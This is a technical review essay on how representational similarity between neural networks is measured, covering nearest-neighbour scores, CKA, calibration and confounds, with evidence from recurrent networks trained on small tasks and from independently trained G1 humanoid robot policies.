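Nayebi's convergence result does not require many tests. Two minimal agents with the same single goal would also correspond, though perhaps only in a few crude distinctions, and a walking agent and a kicking agent need not correspond at all. Broader tests increase the number of distinctions that agents must share. Real policies are unlikely to be exactly minimal. A walking policy may learn many distinctions that its task does not require, and the theorem does not limit how much these vary between seeds.

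## How similarity is measured, and what distorts comparisons with small policies

How similar two walking policies are is an empirical question. The two most common scores, the mutual nearest-neighbour score and centred kernel alignment (CKA), can give conflicting results for the same pair of networks. Both also depend on factors other than what the networks have learned, such as layer width and the number and source of the test inputs. Small control policies differ sharply from large vision and language models in most of these respects.

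### Two scores for five moments of a walk

Suppose that networks A and B each receive the same n inputs. Let A(i) be the set of k inputs that network A places closest to input i, and B(i) the corresponding set for network B. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is

(1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

where the bars count the inputs that the two sets share.

Take five moments of a walk, a to e, and let each network represent a moment by a single number. Network A assigns them 0, 1, 3, 7 and 12. Network B assigns them 0, 1, 7, 3 and 12, so it swaps c and d. With k = 2, the neighbours are:

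| Moment | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | b, d | 0.5 |
| b | a, c | a, d | 0.5 |
| c | a, b | d, e | 0 |
| d | c, e | a, b | 0 |
| e | c, d | c, d | 1 |

The average is 0.4, which is lower than the score expected from two unrelated networks, even though it looks like moderate agreement. If B's neighbours are unrelated to A's, each of A's k neighbours has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being one of B's, so the expected score is k/(n − 1). That is 0.5 in this example, and slightly less than 0.01 with 1,024 inputs and k = 10.

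CKA compares the sizes of the similarities as well as their order. Put the first network's representations of the n inputs in the rows of a matrix X and the second network's in the rows of Y, then subtract the mean from each column. Linear CKA is

‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the two networks' tables of inner products are proportional to each other. Uniform rescaling, like rotation, leaves the score unchanged.

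When each network has a single unit, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of numbers. For the five moments it is 0.70, well above the 0.25 that random shuffling gives on average, whereas the nearest-neighbour score is below chance. The difference is mostly due to moment e, which is far from the others in both networks. Without it, CKA falls to 0.20. A few extreme inputs, or one direction in which activity varies a great deal, can account for most of a high CKA score.

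### Putting 0.16 in context

Huh and colleagues did not interpret their score of 0.16. It is about 16 times the chance level, so vision and language models have something in common. But we can't infer from the chance level how high a score could reasonably be.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*. They used 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images and k = 10, as in the original study. The best match between any layer of a recent vision model and any layer of a language model scored 0.143. Two vision models reached 0.538, and two language models about 0.5. A score of 0.16 is therefore roughly a third of what two networks reach when they receive the same kind of data.

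Part of the gap comes from the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often leave out most of what is in the picture. The score between vision and language models rose above 0.3 with captions that people had written to describe the images. That is higher than the scores of CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained to match images to text, although a newer system of that type scored higher still. When Herbst and colleagues shortened the detailed captions but kept the same images and models, alignment fell.

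A score should therefore be compared with that of a reference pair, measured on the same inputs with the same k. A score of 0.16 would be low for two walking policies that read the same joint sensors, but it might be surprisingly high for a walking policy and a camera-driven arm, which receive very different information.

### How width and depth raise scores

CKA tends to be higher for wide layers even if they have nothing in common. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić explain why in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They consider two layers whose activity is independent random noise. Each unit in one layer has a small accidental correlation with each unit in the other, and CKA adds up the squares of all these correlations. Wider layers have more pairs of units, so the accidents accumulate. If both layers have d units and the noise is equally strong in every direction,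 their calculation implies a CKA of about

d / (n + d).

With 1,024 test inputs, two unrelated layers of 128 units would score 0.11, and two unrelated layers of 4,096 units would score 0.80. The same effect probably explains why two random weight matrices scored about 0.5 in the G1 study by Cheng and colleagues, since the walking policy's first-layer matrix is nearly square, at 128 by 99.

Wide layers also inflate CKA when two networks really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the number of test inputs stays fixed while the layers widen, the measured CKA of two partly similar random representations approaches 1, however weak the true similarity. In a very wide layer, random vectors are almost perpendicular, so every input looks about equally unlike every other input. Both networks then have nearly the same table of similarities, whatever they represent. The nearest-neighbour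 score is much less vulnerable because its chance level does not depend on width.

Depth also raises both scores. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing two walking policies with two hidden layers each gives four pairs, while comparing two models with 32 layers each gives 1,024. The highest of 1,024 scores will usually exceed the highest of four by chance alone. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected increase from chance is at most proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. That limit is 2.2 times as high for the deeper models, though the actual difference is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

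### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with null calibration. They keep one network's representations in order and shuffle the other's, so that the representation of one input is now paired with that of another. Any agreement that remains must be accidental. They repeat this at least 200 times and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

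(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

where s is the original score, or zero if s is below τ. If the reported score is the best over all pairs of layers, each shuffle must also take the best over all pairs, with the same shuffled order in every layer.

Calibration can reverse a comparison between small and large networks. Suppose two layers of 4,096 units have a CKA of 0.85, and two layers of 128 units have a CKA of 0.55. If the thresholds are 0.80 and 0.11, the calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.49. The small networks looked less alike only because they were small. Real activity has more structure than random noise, so the correction is usually smaller, but in the same direction.

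Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the platonic hypothesis's original setting, and measured how strongly alignment correlated with the language model's capability. Calibration reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, and from 0.65 to about zero for a version of CKA already corrected for small samples. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. Calibration therefore removed much of the evidence that CKA increases with capability, but every pair was still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure.

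If a rival explanation of the width effect is right, some of the effect is real. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, object that trained networks are nothing like random noise. They propose that a network represents each object as a combination of a few attributes, each with its own direction in the layer's activity. A wider layer has room to keep these directions closer to perpendicular, so the attributes interfere with each other less and different networks agree more. Across 30 models, the attribute directions they extracted became closer to perpendicular as width increased, while the raw representations did not.

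Both effects could operate at once. Gröger and colleagues tested real vision models on a fixed set of 1,024 images and found that the threshold τ rose with width (correlation 0.88), so at least some of the inflation occurs in trained networks. The disagreement matters a great deal for a study of size, because extra width could increase alignment genuinely, spuriously or both. It hardly affects a study of task breadth if all the networks are equally wide.

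### Beyond a thousand inputs

The nearest-neighbour score still shows similarity after calibration, but what it measures depends on the number of test inputs. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, which can include inputs that are not especially similar. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, a vision model and a language model may both select the only other car. In a large one, both may find closer matches but disagree, because the vision model selects a car in the same pose and the language model selects a caption about the same make of car.

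To test this, Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection they searched for neighbours. With k = 10, the alignment between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image-caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Two models of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 when the collection was enlarged in the same way, so the larger collection alone does not explain the drop. When Koepke and colleagues increased k in proportion to the collection, always counting the closest 1% as neighbours, the alignment between vision and language was stable.

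Vision and language models thus agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions. This also complicates Gröger and colleagues' conclusion, based on calibration, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods. Koepke and colleagues reply that the closest 1% of a thousand inputs is not very local. Stronger language models were more aligned with vision on the small collection, but this trend disappeared with a million pairs and k = 10. It returned when the neighbours were again the closest 1%.

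Alignment may not keep rising with capability among newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that alignment levelled off among the strongest ones when they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst and colleagues attribute part of this levelling off to poor captions. Across 21 language models, they found that the correlation between alignment and scores on a test of general knowledge was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions but 0.66 with detailed ones. They used only 1,024 pairs per measurement, so their result concerns coarse agreement.

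The same problem would arise with robots. Among a thousand moments spread over many walks, the ten nearest to a given moment may be others at the same point in the stride. Two policies could agree on all ten and still differ in how they represent a slight slip or an uneven load. Two policies with the same sensors are more like two vision models than like a vision model and a language model, so their alignment might hold up as the test set grows, but a single score from a thousand moments cannot show whether it does.

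### Which inputs are close, and how close

Calibration seemed to separate local measures, which kept their trend with capability, from global ones, which mostly lost it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison confounds two differences. The nearest-neighbour score is local and CKA is global, but the nearest-neighbour score also records only which inputs are neighbours, whereas CKA depends on how similar the inputs are. Either difference could explain why the nearest-neighbour trend survived calibration and the CKA trend mostly did not.

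To separate them, You and colleagues built a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they found the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the inputs. A tree for n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two trees have in common. Across the same 204 pairs of models, this score generally rose with capability even after calibration.

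They then took distances into account, giving each shared neighbour or link less weight if its length differed between the two networks. Under a mild version of this penalty, the nearest-neighbour score kept 86% of its original value and the spanning-tree score kept 83%. Under a strict version, in which a mismatch of 1% reduced a link's weight by almost two thirds, each kept about 6%. The trend with capability also flattened, which is more informative than the drop in scores, part of which follows automatically from a stricter penalty. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, at both scales, but much less on how far apart they are.

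The evidence is stronger for the local part of this claim than for the global part. An input's link to its nearest neighbour is always part of the minimum spanning tree, and such links make up at least half of the tree. The two scores must therefore overlap, which may help explain their high correlation (0.97) across model pairs. The result still weakens the case that global structure fails to converge, and it is another reason not to rely on CKA alone.

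### Similar inputs make untrained policies look alike

Width makes large networks look too similar to each other, and simple inputs probably do the same for small policies. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, point out that similar inputs tend to have similar representations in the first few layers of any network. Two random networks can have similar kernels even when they compute quite different outputs, because both kernels reflect the similarities among the inputs.

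The size of this effect depends on how many independent quantities the input contains. Suppose that D independent quantities, all equally variable, enter a random linear layer with d units. If there are plenty of test inputs, the CKA between two such layers is about

d / (d + D).

For a layer of 128 units, this CKA is 0.01 with 10,000 independent quantities, 0.56 with 99 and 0.93 with ten. The G1 walking policy receives 99 numbers, but probably far fewer independent quantities, because a walking robot's joints move together in a repeating pattern. Two walking policies could therefore have a high CKA before training. The real policies are nonlinear, which changes the exact figures, but similar joint angles will still tend to produce similar representations.

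Null calibration does not reliably solve this problem. Shuffling tests whether two networks are related at all, and two networks that read the same joint angles are related even without training. In vision, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that untrained networks shared far more dimensions than shuffling could account for, although these differed strongly from the dimensions that trained networks shared.

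In a simulation, Gröger and colleagues fed the same random inputs to unrelated random networks and instead found a calibrated CKA of zero. The formula above suggests how both findings could be right. If an input has many independent dimensions, a random layer preserves little of its similarity structure. Photographs have strong regularities, so a random layer preserves more of their structure, and joint angles during a walk are probably more regular still.

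Comparing trained networks with untrained ones of the same design shows how much of their similarity was there before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports an average CKA of 0.864 for its language models when randomly initialised and 0.612 when trained. Without the untrained baseline, the trained models' similarity might be mistaken for a result of learning.

Trained networks can have learned something in common despite a fall like this, because training may destroy agreement inherited from the input and replace it with a smaller amount of learned agreement. Cui and colleagues try to isolate the learned part by using regression to remove input similarity from each network's table of similarities, then comparing what is left. For a walking policy, this could remove too much, because a good policy may need to treat similar postures similarly. Some of the agreement that looks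 inherited could therefore also be useful, so the corrected and uncorrected scores are best read together.

### Each policy visits different states

Because a robot's actions affect what it senses next, two policies rarely meet the same states, and similar success rates can hide the difference. *Beyond Expected Return* (2023) studies how reproducible training is by comparing repeated training runs for two simulated robots, an ant-like walker and a running half-cheetah. In one analysis, it lists every state that a policy encounters during an episode and measures the distances between the lists. Two methods based on evolution strategies, which improve a policy by testing random variations of it, appeared less reproducible by this measure than by reward.

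The usual remedy is to give both policies the same batch of states. *Population-size-Aware Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Games* (2023) does this before computing CKA for each layer, and *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) compares learning algorithms by the similarities their networks assign to a common set of states. However, no choice of batch is neutral between policies that behave differently.

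If all the states come from policy A, some of them will be rare or new to policy B, and B's training will have done little to shape its response to them. Evidence from language suggests that this would lower the measured alignment. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. Their results fit a pattern in which the noise in a word's representation shrinks with the square root of the word's frequency, so a word that is 100 times as common would have a tenth of the noise. If the same is true of robot states, testing two policies on states from only one of them would understate how similar their representations are.

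Pooling the states of both policies creates the opposite risk. If A takes long strides and B takes short ones, the pooled states may form two separate groups. Nearly any network would represent the two groups differently, and that alone could make CKA high, as moment e did in the example of five moments. Computing CKA separately on A's states, B's states and states that both policies visit often would reveal either problem.

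Policies for different tasks may not accept the same inputs. The G1 policies for walking, dancing and kicking have input layers of different sizes. An experimenter can put the simulated robot in the same physical state for each policy and compute each policy's inputs from that state, but some inputs, such as the commanded walking speed, have no counterpart in a policy for another motion. The experimenter has to choose values for these inputs, and that choice could change the representations.

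The order of the states also matters. A robot records its state many times a second, so consecutive states are almost identical. If the test set contains whole walks, then in any network the ten nearest neighbours of a moment may be the moments just before and after it. The score would be close to 1 and show only that both policies respond smoothly to their sensors. Shuffling individual moments would not correct this, because it would break up sequences that belong together. Gröger and colleagues warn that their guarantees fail for grouped data unless the shuffling preserves the groups. For robots, that could mean exchanging entire walks of equal length while keeping the moments within each walk in order.

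### The minimum for a fair comparison

A study that claims weak alignment among narrow policies, or stronger alignment among broad ones, needs at least four controls.

1. Shared test states. Every policy should receive the same physical states, drawn from the experience of all the policies and spaced far enough apart that successive moments do not count as neighbours. Repeating the measurement with a larger set, at both a fixed k and a fixed percentage, would show whether the agreement is coarse or fine.

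2. Untrained baselines. Several randomly initialised copies of each network should go through the same test. If trained walking policies score 0.8 and untrained ones score 0.75, then 0.8 is little evidence of shared learning. A comparison of trained with untrained policies is also useful, since a high score there would suggest that the trained policies still mostly reflect their inputs.

3. Null calibration. The shuffling should keep each walk intact and repeat every step of the analysis, including any search for the best pair of layers. Choosing the layers in advance is simpler for a policy that has only two hidden layers.

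4. Matched width. The cleanest experiment trains every policy with layers of the same size. When that is impossible, as in a comparison between a walking policy and a vision-language-action model, the experimenter can compress the wider representations to the same number of dimensions. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the alignment between vision and language models, although the language models' layers had between 1,536 and 5,120. They did not test robot policies, which might lose more in compression, so a robot study should report the uncompressed scores as well.

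## Experiments that vary task difficulty and size in small networks

An experimenter who trains networks from scratch can vary size, data or training while keeping the other two fixed. Even a fair comparison of finished models that differ in all three can't show why they are alike. Small networks take little compute to train, so the experiments can be repeated with dozens of random seeds. Neuroscientists have done much of this work because they use small recurrent networks as models of brain circuits. A recurrent network has a layer that receives its own previous activity along with each new input, so it can store information and produce rhythms by itself.

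### Four tasks and 3,400 networks

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks, with 50 seeds for each of 68 experimental settings. They used four tasks:

- Flip-flop: each input channel occasionally carries a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output must hold the value of the latest pulse.
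- Delayed discrimination: two pulses arrive some time apart, and the output must indicate which was larger.
- Sine wave generation: a constant input specifies a frequency, and the output must be a wave of that frequency.
- Path integration: the inputs give speed and direction, and the output must track position in an arena.

The team made the first three tasks harder by adding independent channels that the network had to handle at the same time. A flip-flop network with three channels must distinguish 2³ = 8 combinations of remembered values, and each further channel doubles that number. They extended path integration from two dimensions to three. For delayed discrimination, they also tried longer delays and a version in which the network had to report the size of the difference as well as its sign.

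The networks in the difficulty experiments had 128 units. To study size, the team compared networks of 64, 128 and 256 units, which have about 4,000 to 65,000 recurrent weights. The G1 walking policy falls within that range. Training stopped soon after a network reached an error threshold set for its task, so the networks in each comparison were about equally accurate. Differences in competence therefore can't explain these results, though they might explain those from the study of 78 vision models.

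Huang and colleagues compared the networks at three levels. For behaviour, they tested each network on trials twice as long as those in training (or, in delayed discrimination, with twice the delay) and took the standard deviation of the errors across seeds. For dynamics, they fitted a matrix A to each network that predicts its next state of activity from recent ones. The distance between networks X and Y is

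min ‖A_X − C A_Y C⁻¹‖,

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections C. The distance is 0 if the same rule governs both networks' activity, even along different axes. For weights, they renumbered the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference between the two matrices of recurrent weights.

### Difficulty and size have different effects

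Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics and their behaviour on longer trials more alike, but made their weights less alike. Wider networks were more alike in all three respects.

The team also varied the strength of feature learning, which is how far training reshapes a network's initial activity patterns, and a penalty that pushed the recurrent weights towards a simpler structure. The penalty either set many of these weights to zero or reduced the number of independent patterns in the weight matrix.

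| Change | Behaviour on longer trials | Dynamics | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | More alike | Less alike |
| Wider network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | Less alike | More alike | Less alike |
| Stronger penalty on complex weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The effect of width on weights is less certain than it appears in the table. To compare networks of different widths, Huang and colleagues divided the distance between weight matrices by the number of weights. If the typical size of the entries stays the same, doubling the width of two unrelated matrices doubles the distance between them but quadruples the number of weights, so the corrected distance halves even though the matrices are still unrelated.

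The team estimated the noise floor of their dynamics measure by splitting each network's activity into two parts and comparing them. Distances between networks trained from different seeds averaged about ten times the noise floor, so the differences were real. But the noise floor fell as the tasks became harder, from about 0.030 to 0.014 in path integration. If the scale of the whole measure shrank with difficulty, some of the apparent convergence in dynamics would be an artefact. Dividing each distance by its noise floor would help to show how much.

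The result most relevant to the platonic hypothesis is in an appendix, where Huang and colleagues also compared the networks using singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). Neither task difficulty nor network size had a consistent effect on this measure. SVCCA finds the directions of activity in two networks that correlate best when both receive the same inputs. Like the mutual nearest-neighbour score and CKA, it treats each moment separately and does not measure how activity changes from one moment to the next.

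Huang and colleagues expected this, because a recurrent network computes through changes in its state, and networks with similar dynamics can arrange their states differently. They regard their results as empirical validation of the contravariance principle. That is reasonable for dynamics, but the study provides little evidence that harder tasks or larger networks increase alignment as Huh and colleagues define it. Repeating the experiment with nearest-neighbour scores would test this directly.

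The experiment also provides more evidence about difficulty than about breadth. A three-channel flip-flop runs three copies of one memory task at once, which is harder but adds no new kind of demand. Having the network report the size of a difference as well as its sign comes closer to adding a task. That change made dynamics and behaviour more alike, but the team tried it only in delayed discrimination.

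### Why harder tasks and wider networks might agree

The counting argument and the contravariance principle both explain convergence on hard tasks by the small number of solutions. The feature-learning experiments suggest another explanation. On an easy task, a network can succeed by making small adjustments to its initial random activity patterns, which researchers call lazy learning. Two networks trained from different seeds then remain different because they started out different. A harder task forces both networks to replace more of those patterns. In all four tasks, the harder versions moved the weights further from their starting values, which may also be why the final weights were further apart.

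Huang and colleagues then kept the task the same and strengthened feature learning directly, by changing how they scaled the network's output and learning rate. The networks' dynamics became more alike, even though the task allowed as many solutions as before. More similar dynamics on a harder task therefore do not prove that the task has fewer solutions, because the networks may have kept less of their random initialization.

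Feature learning also complicates experiments on size, because wider networks tend to learn more lazily under ordinary training. The main width experiments rescaled the initial weights and the learning rate to keep feature learning roughly constant. Under ordinary settings, greater width still made networks more alike on most tasks, but on the three-channel flip-flop the widest networks became much lazier and their dynamics were less alike. A robotics team that widened a policy without checking for lazier learning could therefore find either more similarity or less.

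The capacity hypothesis says that larger networks converge because they find better solutions. It doesn't explain the effect of width very well, because the larger networks stopped training at the same error as the smaller ones. Huang and colleagues mention self-averaging as a possible reason. If a network's activity depends on sums over many units, random differences between units tend to cancel out, and they cancel more completely in a wider network. The effect of width is also compatible with the theorems of Yamins and Nayebi, which set only a lower bound. The penalties on complex weights made networks more alike at every level, as one would expect if simplicity bias causes convergence.

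### Shared and individual features of a solution

An earlier study also found that dynamics can agree when static similarity scores do not. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They used 30 seeds for each combination of four recurrent designs, two activation functions (the nonlinear step that each unit applies), three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty. SVCCA and CKA grouped the networks by design and activation function, although all had learned the same task. In one task, some untrained networks were more similar to a trained network than two trained networks with different activation functions were to each other.

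To compare dynamics, the team looked for fixed points, which are states where the activity stays constant until a new input arrives. Networks of every design solved the three-channel flip-flop with eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of remembered values, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points lay between the corners, and activity moved from them towards one corner or another. The team graphed which points led to which, and the graphs were very similar across designs. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because the method could compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, and the team discarded the less than 10% of networks that differed.

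On other tasks, even the dynamics differ between seeds. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, 2021) gives an example with only two units and four weights. The network starts in state (1, 0) and must be in state (0, 1) after ten units of time. Only the state at that moment counts, so networks can solve the task in different ways. Of 10,000 networks trained from random initial weights, some settled near the target, some kept circling past it, and others passed through it once and then faded towards zero.

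The team also trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three larger tasks. In one, the network receives two pulses and must wait for the same interval that separated them before producing its own. Some networks start a countdown at the first pulse and return to an earlier point in it when the second arrives. If the second pulse is very late, these networks respond before it arrives. Other networks cycle through a series of states while they wait for the second pulse, then time their response in a different region of activity. Four types of solution accounted for 93% of the networks. All of them worked on the intervals used in training, so the team had to test longer and shorter intervals to expose many of the differences.

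Turner and colleagues do not know why some tasks have several solutions and others essentially one, but they conjecture that it depends on how much of the output the task specifies. The three tasks used by Maheswaranathan and colleagues require an informative output at every moment, whereas Turner and colleagues' tasks require one only at the end of a trial.

Networks can differ even when the task specifies the output completely. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two rearrangements of five objects or two numbers on a clock. All the networks used the same algorithm, which turns each element into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and reads the answer from the product. But several families of matrices work for each group, and networks trained from different random seeds learned different families. They also varied in how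 many families they learned and in what order.

Such a choice can affect alignment, as an example with a 113-hour clock shows. Suppose network A places the hours in order around a circle, while network B moves five times as far around the circle for each hour. Both networks can add hours by adding angles. In A, the nearest neighbours of hour 0 are hours 1 and 112. In B, they are hours 45 and 68, because 5 × 45 = 225 and 5 × 68 = 340 are each one away from a multiple of 113. The mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 2 and linear CKA are both 0. Real networks use several such circles at once, so two networks would have some in common, but alignment can evidently be very low between networks that run the same algorithm. Weak alignment between two walking policies would therefore be compatible with weak universality.

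### Building blocks for many tasks

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied recurrent networks that each learn 15 short tasks. In one task, the network sees a direction, remembers it during a delay and then reports it. In another, it reports the opposite direction. The networks built their solutions from a shared set of dynamical motifs, such as attractors (states towards which activity settles), decision boundaries and rotations. Tasks that require memory of a continuous quantity, such as an angle, could share a ring attractor, a loop of stable states with one position for each angle.

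This is a within-model comparison, so it doesn't show that another network would develop the same motifs. Some evidence suggests that the ring does recur. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) describes a ring-like set of states in a network trained on 15 tasks from the same family. But networks that learn only the direction-memory task also have the ring, so task breadth isn't necessary for it. Breadth does favor using the ring for several purposes.

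### Solutions that ordinary training does not find

Agreement between seeds could mean that a task has only one good solution, or that training keeps choosing the same one. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, separated these possibilities by rewarding networks for being different. They first trained a reference network in the usual way. They then trained a new network on the same task to minimise

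L + λS,

where L is the error on the task, S is how well a linear map can predict the reference network's activity from the new network's, and λ is the strength of the penalty. They left out of S the part of the activity that directly produces the output, because any correct network must share it. In a further round, they penalised a third network for resembling either of the earlier two.

Qian and Pehlevan had good reason not to use CKA as the penalty, because a network could make CKA fall almost to zero without really changing its solution. It could keep the reference solution in a few directions of its activity and fill the rest with large fluctuations unrelated to the task. Such fluctuations could also arise by accident in robot policies, which is another way a low CKA score can mislead when comparing them.

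For comparison, they trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three tasks, with ten seeds at each of four scales of initial weights. The tasks were the three-channel flip-flop, the direction-memory task, and one in which the network adds up one of two noisy signals and ignores the other. On each task, all the networks learned the same kind of solution, and a linear map could predict one network's activity from another's almost perfectly.

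The penalised networks solved the tasks differently. In the flip-flop task, the stable corners of the cube disappeared. In the direction-memory task, the network had no ring attractor and stored the direction in activity that kept rotating during the delay. The cube that appeared in every design in the 2019 study is therefore a product of ordinary training, and the flip-flop task doesn't require it.

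Ordinary networks usually did better than the alternatives under the conditions used in training, and the alternative flip-flop networks made small but visible errors. With a strict enough limit on error, some of them might not count as solutions. But on the direction-memory task, one alternative clearly outperformed the ordinary networks when the noise was high and the delay took up most of the trial.

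These findings fit the simplicity bias hypothesis of Huh and colleagues better than their argument from task generality. If training consistently reaches the same one of several workable solutions, agreement between seeds is weak evidence of how many solutions the task allows. A better test of the task generality argument would be to run the penalised search on networks that must learn one task, then five, then 15. If added tasks eliminate solutions, alternatives should become harder to find or lose more accuracy. Qian and Pehlevan recommend experiments with multiple tasks for this reason, but their own networks each learned only one.

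### How far the results apply to robots

The networks in these experiments are about the right size to compare with narrow robot policies, but most of their tasks, including some movement tasks, have a fixed target output. For example, *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies* trained networks of 50 units to reproduce recorded muscle activity at eight speeds. A walking robot's reward usually doesn't specify the exact motor commands, so if Turner and colleagues' conjecture is right, walking policies should vary more than networks trained on a fixed target.

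Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) used a looser target in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*. They trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms. The training objective depended only on how much of the output's power was in the right frequency band, so any waveform in that band would do. In every run, the slowest rhythm had a relatively independent population of units. The networks differed in how they switched between rhythms and in how the three faster rhythms shared units. No comparison group had a fixed waveform, so the experiment can't show that the loose target caused the variation.

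A more basic difference is that none of these networks controls a body, so their outputs don't affect their next inputs. It isn't clear whether controlling a body would make policies more or less alike. Differences in gait could make them less alike, but the body also provides some of the timing that a recurrent network without one must generate internally. A walking robot's joint sensors show roughly where it is in its stride, so its policy may not need an internal rhythm. The G1 walking policy has no recurrent layer, so its rhythm must come from the feedback loop between the policy and the body.

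The finding that harder tasks make dynamics more alike therefore has no direct counterpart in the hidden layers of such a policy. One could look for a similar effect in the policy and body together by fitting a rule to the robot's motion. For the hidden layers alone, the closest result is the SVCCA one, which showed no consistent effect of difficulty or size.

Another difference is that most of these networks learned from the correct output at each moment, while the G1 policy learned by trial and error. In a later article of the same title, Huang and Rajan (2026) advise researchers who want a diverse set of networks to use small ones or to make them learn lazily. Narrow robot policies are small, but they may not learn lazily. A robotics team could measure how much the weights and activity patterns change during training to find out whether differences between seeds are left over from the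 random start.

Finally, matching activity in normal operation may hide differences that matter to a robot. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) constructs two small linear networks that produce identical activity from a given starting state and have the same eigenvalues, which determine how quickly patterns of activity grow or fade. Yet disturbing the same unit in both networks has a lasting effect on a second unit in one network and no effect on that unit in the other. Two walking policies could likewise look identical on level ground but respond differently to a push, so the test states should include recoveries from pushes as well as steady walking.

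## What independently trained single-task policies share

Very few researchers have compared the internal activity of robot policies trained separately on a single task. Most of the evidence comes from weights, and the largest collection comes from the G1 policies of Cheng and colleagues. The first layers of these policies are very similar across seeds, but some robots walk well with hidden layers that have learned nothing.

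### 750 training runs for each motion

For each of three motions (walking, dancing and a spinning kick), Cheng and colleagues started 750 training runs with different seeds and kept eight snapshots from the end of each run. That makes 6,000 networks per motion, but snapshots from the same run are closely related, so only the 750 runs are independent. The dancing and kicking policies have 40,093 parameters, compared with 33,053 for walking, mostly because they also receive the target angle and velocity of every joint in a reference motion they must copy. For all three motions, the policies succeed in more than 99% of simulated trials on average.

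The team collected the networks to train a generative model that produces the weights of new policies, some of which worked on a real G1. They also examined what the original policies had in common, concentrating on the first layer, where each weight connects a known sensor reading to one hidden unit.

They took large weights as a sign that an input matters. Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) provide some support for this assumption in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. After removing small weights from trained agents, they found that the agents could do without some inputs entirely. Weight size is still only a rough guide, because a large weight has no effect if later layers ignore the unit it feeds.

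For each joint, Cheng and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the weights over all 128 units and 50 seeds. After they adjusted for overall size, the pattern of weights across joints was nearly the same for all three motions. The waist joints and the hip joints that swing the legs forwards and backwards had the largest weights, followed by the other leg joints and then the arms. Joint positions and the direction of gravity also had larger weights than the previous action or the command. The team calls this pattern a kinematic prior, meaning built-in knowledge of how the body moves. They compare it with the human body, in which the trunk mainly provides stability and the limbs provide movement.

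An average over 50 seeds can hide large differences between individual networks. The CKA scores are more informative about these differences because they compare networks individually. The scores range from 0.92 to 0.94 within a motion and from 0.69 to 0.82 between motions. They cover the 58 inputs that all three motions share, a position and a velocity for each of the 29 joints.

However, the team found that the 128 first-layer units of one network were not the same as those of another in a different order. This rules out a complete match between units at that layer but leaves open how many have partners. The result is compatible with the theorems of Yamins and Nayebi, which guarantee partners only for the units that a task requires.

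The team also added random noise to the weights of trained networks, in proportion to the spread of the weights in each layer. Noise of 5% had little effect on any motion. At 10%, the walking policies still succeeded 96% of the time, but success fell to 63% for dancing and 65% for the kick. The more complex motions tolerated less noise, as one might expect if hard tasks have fewer solutions. But this is only weak support for the contravariance principle, because a network can be sensitive to noise even if many other solutions exist.

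### From weights to activity

These scores compare which inputs the first layers read and how they combine them, not the activity that results, but the two are related. Let W be the matrix of first-layer weights, and let x and y be the sensor readings at two moments. Before the nonlinear step, and leaving aside the constant offsets, the inner product of the layer's activity at those moments is

xᵀWᵀWy.

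Two networks with the same WᵀW assign the same similarity to every pair of moments at this stage, even if none of their units match. A weight CKA near 1 is therefore some evidence that first-layer activity is aligned too.

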